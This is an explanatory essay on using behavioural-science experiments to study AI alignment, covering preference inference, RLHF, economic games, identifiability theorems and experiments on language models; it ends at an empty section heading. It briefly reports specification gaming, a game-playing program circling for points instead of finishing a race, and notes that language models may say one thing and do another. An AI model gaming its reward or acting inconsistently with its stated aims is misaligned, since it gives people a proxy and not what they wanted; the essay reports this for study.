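# Behavioural Science as a Method for Studying AI Alignment

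## What behavioural science can ask about alignment

Behavioural science is the study of what people do and the conditions under which they act differently. Psychologists and economists developed its main tool, the controlled experiment, in which a researcher changes one feature of a situation, holds the rest fixed and records how people act. Since about 2019, a growing number of researchers have used such experiments to study artificial intelligence (AI), both the systems themselves and the people who train them, consult them and hand tasks to them. Much of this work concerns language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text and underlie current chatbots and AI agents.

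Behavioural scientists are drawn to the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts as people intend, prefer or value. Definitions differ by a word or two. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, call a system aligned if it reliably does what humans want. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, write of systems that behave "in ways that humans prefer". The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) names intentions, preferences and values together in the "Align" part of *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025). The choice of word matters because an experiment that measures one of these things may not measure the others.

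### Instructions, preferences and values

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to order the cheapest meat it can find for the week's dinners. Whenever the assistant puts chicken in the basket, he swaps it for steak. He also believes that raising animals for slaughter is wrong, and feels bad about eating meat. Ordering chicken would follow his instruction, ordering steak would match his choices, and ordering lentils would fit his values. Whichever the assistant orders, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is aligned.

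Gabriel (2020) draws these distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An instruction is what a person tells the system to do. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices, such as the swaps for steak. (A stated preference is what the person says he wants or would choose, and the two often differ. BIT's example is a saver who wants to put money aside for retirement but keeps "liking" suggestions for risky stocks.) Values, in Gabriel's scheme, concern what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

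Gabriel finds fault with every candidate. An AI that follows instructions to the letter gives people what they asked for even when it isn't what they want, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In a real case, a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that does what people mean avoids this problem, but people also mean to do foolish or harmful things.

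One technical weakness of revealed preferences is that many sets of goals fit the same behaviour. The man may choose steak for the taste, because it cooks faster or because his children refuse chicken, and an assistant can't tell which from the swaps alone. Choices also cover only the situations people meet, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. And some people have learned to want little because they never had much. Values avoid several of these problems, but someone has to choose the values and have the right to choose them. Because of that difficulty, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, instead of whether it is aligned in the abstract.

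Experiments can show what instructions people give, what they choose and what they believe, but not which of these an AI system ought to follow. Gabriel makes the familiar philosophical argument that people can be mistaken, so no amount of data about what they do or believe can settle what anyone ought to do.

In practice, developers mostly target preferences, using human feedback training. They start with a language model trained to continue text, have it write two or more responses to the same request, and ask a human rater to pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give each response a score *r*. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model, by trial and error, towards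 responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Both methods train the model towards what raters picked, and the raters are usually not the people who will use the system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) classes reward models and preference data as proxies, which may fail to capture what people wanted.

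### How a behavioural experiment works

BIT describes an experiment on false memories that illustrates most of the method. People watched a video of a crime, and the researchers split them into four groups. Three groups then got questions designed to plant false memories, one from a generative AI chatbot, one from a scripted chatbot, and one from a survey. The fourth group got no such questions. More than a third of the generative AI group later reported false memories, far more than in any other group. After a week, they still had these memories and held them with more confidence.

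The control group got no leading questions, so it shows how many false memories people form without them. The survey group did get leading questions, so the difference between it and the generative AI group reflects what the chatbot added to the effect of the questions.

Such comparisons work only if the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment, by coin toss or computer, achieves this by putting forgetful or suggestible people in each group in roughly equal numbers. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the effect of the one thing that was varied. Researchers can also randomise things other than people. Irving and Askell cite a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply, although the résumés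 were otherwise identical. The employers did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave better than usual.

Economists add real payment. Someone who says he would give a stranger half of $10 loses nothing by saying so, and someone who has to part with the $5 does. Paying people according to their choices turns a stated preference into a revealed one, though usually at small stakes. (What the equivalent would be for a language model, which has nothing to spend the money on, is less clear.)

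Many researchers also register a public plan before they collect data, stating their hypotheses, the number of participants and the comparison that will count as the result. Without one, a team can measure many outcomes and report only those that seem to show an effect. If it measures twenty unrelated outcomes and accepts the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false positive on each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect where none exists.

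Four games, normally played for real money, come up again and again in this research:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the other player accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing.
- In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other has no say. Fear of refusal therefore can't explain a generous split.
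- In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to hand to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three. The trustee then decides how much to give back, and is free to keep it all.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

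The games measure behaviour precisely, but they don't show which behaviour is right. Irving and Askell illustrate this with the trust game. One community may expect a trustee to return at least half of what the investor handed over, while another may expect something else. To learn the norm, a researcher has to ask players how much a trustee *should* return, because asking how much most trustees *do* return yields a different number.

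### People, AI systems, and the two together

Researchers studying alignment can run experiments on people to learn what they want, how consistently they want it and how well they judge an AI system's work. They can also experiment on AI systems, changing one feature of a system's situation to see how its behaviour changes. Or they can put a person and an AI system together and study the result, such as the decision the person reaches after taking advice. Results about the pair don't necessarily follow from separate results about the person and the system.

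A model that performs well alone does not necessarily help people make better decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Three large language models (LLMs), working alone, identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through the scenarios with either a model or any source they liked. People who used a model made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search, as Reuters (2026) reported when the study came out in *Nature Medicine*.

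The models had the knowledge, but the outcome also depended on what people thought to mention and what they took from the replies, and testing the model alone measures neither. Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real people, because language models playing the role did better than the real participants and behaved differently, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The exact result may not generalise, since the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, newer ones may draw more out of a user, and the participants were acting out scripted illnesses. Still, finding out whether a newer model would close the gap requires testing it with people.

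### How the proposal developed

The case for this kind of research began twice in early 2019, from opposite ends.

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, reasoned that nobody can write human values down as a set of rules, so developers will have to ask people many questions and train systems on the answers. Only the engineering would remain if people answered reliably, but they have biases, lack expertise and can think through only so much. The quality of their answers is therefore an empirical question, and few machine-learning researchers know how to study it.

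Irving and Askell's paper concentrates on a training scheme called debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the most convincing argument will be the true one, but that depends on the judge. AI systems in 2019 could not argue well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. They had tried this informally. In one game the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge could check at most one pixel from each debater, and the honest debater usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. Neither was a proper experiment, and the paper was largely a call for social scientists who could design one. Language models now argue fluently, so there is much less need for people to stand in for the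 debaters, but it is still uncertain whether human judges will find the true argument the most convincing.

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field that would observe machines as ethologists observe animals. At the time, the people who studied AI systems were mostly the people who built them, and they mostly checked whether a system did its job. The paper borrowed the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. Watching from outside made sense because companies keep their code and training data secret, and because even the full code often does not let anyone predict what a system will do.

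"Machine behaviour" covered much more than alignment, including credit scoring, share trading and driverless cars. It dealt with single machines, groups of machines, and groups that mix machines and people. It also warned against reading human or animal traits into the results. Finally, it warned against shifting blame onto machines, just as studying why dogs bite doesn't excuse a dog's owner.

Researchers can question language models in words, which changed what such a field could do. In *Machine Psychology* (2024, first version 2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues therefore proposed experimental psychology in place of ethology, with language models as the participants. The approach relates a model's inputs to its outputs without examining its inner workings, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internals are secret. Hagendorff and colleagues put little trust in asking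 a model about itself, since its answers to personality or morality questionnaires shift with the wording of the request. They prefer tests that predict the model will do Y if it has ability X, and Z if it does not. How strongly doing Y indicates X depends on how well the controls rule out other reasons for doing Y. Failing to do Y is weaker evidence that the model lacks X, because the model may have the ability and not show it on that occasion.

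Neither of these programmes for studying machines tries to explain what people want. In 2025, BIT argued that people and AI influence each other, and drew on a study of faces that were an even blend of happy and sad. People called the faces sad 53% of the time. An AI model trained on those judgements called them sad 65% of the time, and people who then took advice from the model did so 61% of the time. Advice from other people had no such effect. If human judgements shift like this, a system trained once on people's first reactions will change the very judgements it was trained to match. BIT proposes practical remedies, such as telling raters to reward responses that make users re-examine their assumptions.

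*AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) returns to Irving and Askell's starting point. Voudouris, Irving and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), point out that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing training data and rating responses to auditing finished systems and overseeing them at work. They call for a research programme on five bottlenecks in that supervision, including biased judgement and limited attention. Irving and Askell's 2019 paper looked mainly at how people judge arguments during training; this one adds the supervision of AI agents already carrying out tasks.

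The proposals disagree about whether there is a right answer for people to reach when they make a judgement. Irving and Askell think there usually is, and define it as what a person would say if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and her biases pointed out to her. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, likewise assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that someone could in theory know. On that assumption, an experimenter can mark raters right or wrong and look for ways to improve their scores. But *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes values as depending on context, differing between cultures and changing over time. BIT's evidence on shifting judgements fits that description better.

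Whether an experimenter can check someone's answer depends on the task. If a rater has to say whether a piece of code works, the experimenter can run it. There is no such test for the man and his steak, so the experimenter can report only what he chose, what he said, and how both changed with the circumstances.

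## What people's words and choices reveal about their values

The man who swaps chicken for steak also says that it is wrong to raise animals for slaughter, so his stated preferences conflict with his revealed ones. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, but either kind of evidence can mislead.

### How words mislead

People sometimes say what makes them look good. Less obviously, they often don't know what motivates them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) recount in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people explaining a choice often give a plausible theory of what should have mattered, and can even explain choices they never made.

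Chen and colleagues compared what people said they wanted from an AI system with what they rated highly. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as being factual, safe or creative, from 0 to 100. Each person then held up to seven conversations. Up to four language models answered the opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 scored answers. Comparing answers to the same message removes the effect of generous raters and easy questions.

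Length was the strongest predictor of an answer's score, though the survey had not mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than competing answers scored about 5.6 points higher when other measured features were equal. Safety averaged 80 out of 100 in the survey, yet cautious phrases in an answer made almost no difference to its score.

The mismatch between people's stated priorities and their choices came partly from how the researchers measured the attributes, so it isn't good evidence that people misreport their priorities. Counting caveats is a crude measure of safety, and most such counts were only weakly related to what participants perceived. When Chen and colleagues replaced the counts with other participants' impressions of each model, they found that people who cared relatively more about an attribute gave relatively higher scores to models that others found strong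 on it. Length may also stand in for other qualities, since participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, and perhaps they were. The researchers didn't vary length at random, so the study can't show whether people preferred long answers for their length or their content.

People's specific remarks were more informative than their general priorities. Those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other conversations, but their ratings of the seven attributes did not predict this.

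### How choices mislead

People's choices reflect their beliefs and mistakes as well as what they want. A driver who takes the slow road into town may enjoy the view or wrongly believe the motorway is closed. A chess player who loses her queen usually did not want to lose it.

Researchers have built whole fields on inferring wants from behaviour anyway. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, under which those actions make sense. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with its older counterpart in economics. The methods can be very useful. One team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to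 24%. But both fields run into the same problem as the assistant watching the swaps for steak: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. (Language models may also say one thing and do another, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out.)

### Written instructions against thirteen choices

People's words and choices may both mislead an AI agent about what they want, but one may still be a better guide than the other. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two for choices between gambles. Ellis and Huang worry about cases like that of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with a very long layover, which he never thought to rule out.

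The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could see summary figures for each lottery, such as the average payment and how much payments varied. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own choices as they did so. Next, they decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs similar to the first 13.

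Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's 13 earlier choices and gave another copy her written instructions. Each copy then predicted her 13 new choices, and its match rate is the share it got right. Her bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either her own or one an agent had made for her, so she had good reason to choose sincerely and write helpful instructions. She did not know that her new choices would be used to score the predictions. People sometimes choose differently when they know they are training an AI system, and had she known, she might have followed her own instructions just to prove them right.

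The agent given the choices got 74% right, and the agent given the instructions got 71%. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounts to less than half a question in 13. It looks larger when compared with the 65% scored by an agent that knew nothing about the person, because the choices added nine points to that score and the instructions added six. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, scored 75%, so the AI agent was probably using most of the useful information in the choices.

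Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices were informative. Ellis and Huang included three kinds of question. In easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better. In hard pairs, the average payments were closer or the comparison was subtler. "Behavioral" pairs tested whether people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Two hard or two behavioural choices matched the instructions, while two easy ones reached only 68%. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so we learn little about the person from the answer.

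The participants' difficulty seems to have been putting their preferences into words. When Claude instead wrote the instructions from each person's 13 choices, an agent following them got 73% right. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used words like "expected" and "value" where people wrote "highest" and "chance". But in a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, the instructions GPT wrote did no better than people's own.

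The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. One difference between these groups was how often they broke the standard theory. A behavioural question might offer a sure prize or an 80% chance of a bigger one. A later question offers a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the bigger one. The second question divides both chances by four, so under the theory a person should pick the same prize both times. Many people take the sure prize in the first question but try for the bigger one in the second, a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous.

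Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder for people to describe but still show in their choices.

Participants could not reliably tell which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Although 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, those expectations were often wrong.

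The experiment also favours choices by design, because it counts an answer as right when it correctly predicts another choice. This is reasonable for small gambles, since few people have convictions about lotteries that their choices contradict. If the same experiment were run on the man's shopping, an agent that had seen his basket would have correctly predicted more steak and beaten an agent that had read his views on animals and ordered lentils. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ, for instance because she is impatient or wants to look good.

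### The refused two dollars

It is also unclear whether choices can show what someone values at all. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer with $10 offers a responder $2. The responder refuses, so both get nothing. If she cared only about her own money and chose well, she would have taken the $2.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explain such refusals by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For a player i who gets x_i while the other player j gets x_j, their utility function is

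U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second is what she loses by being behind, α_i for each dollar, and the third is what she loses by being ahead, β_i for each dollar. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α_i, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

If the responder accepts, she has $2 and is $6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she refuses, both players get nothing, so her utility is 0. Refusing is better when 2 − 6α < 0, which means α > 1/3. So if she chooses the option with the higher utility for her, her refusal shows that being a dollar behind bothers her more than a third as much as gaining a dollar pleases her.

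More offers would narrow the range. She will refuse any share of the money below α/(1 + 2α), so if she refuses $2 but accepts $3, her α lies between 1/3 and 3/4. Fehr and Schmidt guessed from earlier ultimatum experiments that about 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. If that guess is right, 70% of people would refuse the $2.

People with these preferences can look completely selfish to an observer who sees them only in a competitive market. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a market game in which nine proposers compete to have a single responder accept their offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting essentially all the money. The formula predicts this for any values of α and β, because no single proposer can prevent the inequality and each would rather win than lose.

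The responder might also refuse the $2 even if she doesn't mind being behind, for example out of habit. Civai (2013), in *Rejecting unfairness*, argues that turning down an unequal split can be people's default response when they have no reason to do otherwise. Perhaps the responder refuses lopsided deals as a rule and never considered this one on its merits. She may care only about money and regret the refusal afterwards.

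She may also have refused in error, because she misread the rules and expected a second, better offer, or because she pressed the wrong button. Economists usually treat error as random and assume that a responder who wants only money refuses $2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(2/σ)), where σ is the size of the random error in dollars. (Developers use this formula to train reward models, dividing the difference in scores by σ.) If σ is about 2.9, she refuses one time in three, although refusing gets her nothing she wants.

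The strangest explanation is that she has the opposite values and always chooses the option worth least to her. A responder with an α of 1/2, for whom accepting an offer is worth −1 and refusing it is worth 0, will refuse. A responder with reversed values, for whom accepting is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, will also refuse if she always picks the option worth least to her. The two will make the same choice on every other offer too. Nobody believes this of a real person, but her refusals don't rule it out.

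Economists face a milder version of the same choice. Fehr and Schmidt keep the assumption that people choose rationally but change the assumption about what they want. They contrast this with learning models of economic games, which still assume that people are selfish but no longer assume that they choose rationally.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Several explanations can fit a single refusal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem would remain even if an AI system knew the responder's policy, π, which describes what she would do in every possible situation.

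They then model her policy, π, as the result of a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her skill, biases and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. The AI system's task is to find the right pair.

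The main part of Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The system therefore cannot rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone, however much of that behaviour it knows. If the observer fixes the planner in advance, behaviour does narrow down the reward function, which is how the refusal gave α > 1/3.

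An assistant that settles on the wrong reward function could serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short of the best it could have done. This shortfall is at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three pairs that nobody would accept:

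- The planner follows π regardless, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The responder wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The planner picks whatever scores highest at that moment, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The planner picks whatever scores lowest at that moment, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She always does what she least wants.

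Each of these needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of π. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because running p on R produces π. The three absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

If (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does the reversed pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. The reversed pair is almost as simple, because two minus signs hardly lengthen a program. So even if simplicity led the system to the right values, it would give no reason to prefer them to their exact opposite.

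Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but don't prove it. They think a sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to contain information about which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to treat this effect as a bias and include its strength in each case. Even a complete record of what people paid wouldn't show that any of it was a mistake.

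This step is open to doubt. The responder's behaviour comes from her brain, and the shortest program for that behaviour may be one that describes what she wants and how she plans. The sensible pair would then be as simple as any other. The argument may also prove too much, since "laws" that merely list every event could explain the physical world, and physicists can ignore that possibility.

However, neither doubt helps with the reversed pair. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for building a bridge. But an assistant could do opposite things for the responder depending on which of two accounts of her it accepts, even if both accounts always make the same predictions.

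### How people read one another

One objection is that people infer each other's values from behaviour all the time. Friends who saw the responder turn down $2 would agree that she felt insulted, and they would often be right. Their success is hard to explain if her behaviour fits every possible set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share assumptions about one another, which observation alone does not supply. For instance, people might assume that most others want money and respect, that people usually act in line with what they want, and that what someone does when drunk or rushed is a poor guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what it means to choose well. An observer needs some of them to infer people's wants from their behaviour.

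The reply explains why people agree with one another, but not why their shared assumptions should be true. The most likely reason they would be true is that people are alike. The friend can imagine how she would feel if offered $2, and her own reaction is evidence about other people that a system observing from outside doesn't have.

People who are less alike also agree less about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research on Allais's problem, where people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If one of Ellis and Huang's participants took the sure prize in one pair of options and gambled in the other, an AI agent working for them would have to judge whether they had made a mistake or valued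 certainty. A good agent would correct a mistake but respect a preference for certainty.

The theorem still applies if the observer asks the responder why she refused, because speaking is behaviour too and her policy already includes everything she would say. A planner that always errs could make her always say the opposite of what she wants. To treat her answer as evidence, the observer has to assume that people tend to say what they want when they have no reason to lie. That is a good assumption, but it doesn't come from observation. Language models presumably pick up many such assumptions from human writing, which is full of people explaining one another's motives. Anyone who relies on what the models picked up is assuming that those explanations were mostly right.

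Another option is to examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These motives are opposites, but either would lead her to call. An observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob could tell which motive she had. To see that in a human brain, the observer would have to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob. In practice, people would watch what Alice does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her behaviour then would also require assumptions about her.

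### Assumptions that experiments can test

Every inference from behaviour to preferences needs some model of how preferences produce behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a complete model for people would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Experimenters use simpler models. They usually assume that people choose what best serves their wants, understand the situation and hold correct beliefs about it, make random errors that follow a fixed distribution, and keep the same preferences from one task to the next. Further experiments can test some of these assumptions.

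A variant called the impunity game tests several explanations of the refused $2 at once. In this game the responder can still refuse her share, but the proposer keeps his regardless. Someone with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences should never refuse. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her, as before, and refusing now leaves her $8 behind with nothing, which is worth −8α. The other explanations predict different things:

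| Explanation of the refusal | What she wants | How she chooses | In the impunity game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being behind | Money, and not to be behind | Well | She accepts |
| Habit | Perhaps only money | She refuses lopsided offers as a rule | She refuses as often as before |
| Random error | Only money | Well, apart from random slips | She refuses as often as before |
| Anger | Perhaps only money | Her anger overrides her interests | She refuses about as often as before |
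| Opposite values | To have less and be behind | She always picks what she least wants | She accepts |

In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had people play both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. Proposers could offer only an even split or an 80:20 split in their own favour, and did not know which game they were in, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders, who did know, refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

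Random error could explain the first figure, but it would predict the same figure for the impunity game, where the responder loses just as much by refusing. Unthinking habit fails as an explanation for the same reason. The 33.3% is well below the 70% implied by Fehr and Schmidt's guess, so the experiment supports the kind of preference they describe better than it supports their numbers.

The evidence on whether anger drives refusals is mixed. Responders in Buskens and colleagues' 2023 experiment reported more anger in the impunity game, where they refused less often, and frowning at an offer, measured by electrodes on their faces, did not predict refusing it. But Buskens and colleagues also report earlier studies in which people refused about as often in both games. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012) also argues, from ultimatum games with anonymous players,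 that emotion can drive refusals. The 2023 experiment is probably the better test of whether consequences matter, because its responders dealt with real proposers and met unfair offers equally often in both games, which was not true of several earlier experiments.

Even if anger is not the cause, the responder may not care about equality as such. Refusing the $2 makes the outcome equal, but it also punishes a mean proposer, and the impunity game removes both effects at once. To separate them, an experimenter could let a random draw set the offer, so that there is nobody to punish. No experiment can rule out the reversed pair in the last row of the table, because it always predicts the same behaviour as the pair it reverses, so experimenters reject it by assumption.

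It is easier to check whether people understand the situation. Ellis and Huang excluded anyone who failed a short comprehension quiz, and the agent that had seen people's choices predicted 99% of their answers to easy questions, so participants were not clicking at random. But people may also choose not to know something. In *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers*, Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues (2024) ran an ultimatum game with 1,370 participants. Some responders did not know how much money the proposer had started with, so an offer of $1 might be half of $2 or a tenth of $10. These responders could find out for free, but 53% chose not to.

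Responders who did not look up the size of the pot refused only 6% of offers, while those who looked refused 39% of unfair ones. Together, the two groups refused about as often as responders who had been told the size from the start. Offer and colleagues conclude that people look for the information if they would punish an unfair offer and ignore it if they would not. Accepting an offer doesn't show that a responder doesn't mind getting less than the other player if she doesn't know whether she is getting less, so an experimenter who assumed that everyone knew the size of the pot would misread these acceptances.

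Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing whether preferences stay the same by estimating each person's α and β from one game and using them to predict what she does in others. Results from the dictator game count against the simplest version of their formula, which predicts that a person will give away half of the money if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. In one experiment, about 60% of people gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt can account for this by changing the formula so that the dislike of being ahead grows faster than the gap in money. The change is plausible, but each such adjustment makes it easier to fit the formula to whatever people do.

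Values are harder to infer from choices over time. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would also take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. It conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that a day's delay matters equally whenever it comes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them. An assistant managing such a person's savings would have seen her be patient about next month and impatient about today, but could not work out from her choices which of the two preferences to serve.

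## AI systems as experimental subjects

A language model normally retains nothing between separate conversations, so unlike a person, it can answer a reworded question as if it had never seen the original. Researchers can therefore put every version of a question to the same model, without worrying whether two groups of people were alike to begin with. They can do this thousands of times at little cost, although it is hard to determine what the answers are evidence of.

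### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Do you approve of eating meat? Yes or no", and it answers yes. Huang (2026) points out that this answer expresses approval, uses the word "yes" and picks the option printed first, all at once. The usual check is to also ask "Do you oppose eating meat?" A model with a settled view should answer no. If it answers yes again, something other than a view is affecting the answer, but the researcher can't tell whether it is the word "yes" or the order of the options.

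Huang's solution is to cross the three features. The researcher asks about approval and about opposition, prints the options in both orders, and uses two sets of answer labels, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. A model that always picks the first option will appear to favour meat in four versions and oppose it in the other four. Sorting the answers by printed order then shows that the model was choosing by position.

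The way a dilemma is presented can change a model's answer. In an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars, covered in Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change what a model chose. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reworded 2,939 dilemmas while keeping the moral conflict the same. Shifts of perspective changed the verdict more than a fifth of the time, and edits meant to push the verdict one way changed it about a tenth of the time.

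A model's answers can also vary when the question stays the same. A language model chooses each piece of text from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1 the model uses its probabilities as they are, and at 0 it nearly always takes the most likely continuation, though commercial models vary a little even then. A researcher therefore has to ask each version of a question several times to tell whether the answers to two versions differ by more than the answers to the same version do between runs.

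Controls work much as they do in experiments on people. If a model changes its advice after a user adds a fact, the cause may be the fact or just the extra message. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) therefore included conversations in which the user's extra message was about the weather.

### A thousand runs of one model

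*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of 112 people with those made in 50 sessions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The people are an imperfect sample of humanity, but the sessions are more like one person answering 50 times with her memory wiped in between. They provide a lot of evidence about GPT-4o under those instructions and very little about language models in general. When Lu and colleagues ran the same prisoner's dilemmas on two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, the rate of cooperation on the first move fell from 97% to 1 or 2%.

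The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a researcher tests m models with k runs each. Let B be the variance between models and W the variance between runs of the same model. The variance of her overall average, as an estimate for models in general, is

B/m + W/(mk)

Running one model more times reduces the random error in measuring that model, but not the error from using it to represent other models. If models' cooperation rates typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, a researcher who runs one model a thousand times is still unsure of the average rate by about 30 points. Running twelve models ten times each, 120 runs in all, reduces that uncertainty to about 10 points. Even this estimate is optimistic, because models trained on much the same text aren't independent of one another.

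Many runs of one model are the right sample for a company that plans to use that model with fixed instructions. The company will still need to test many different situations, because fifty runs of one dilemma are little help in predicting how the model will respond to another.

### Tests that the model has already read

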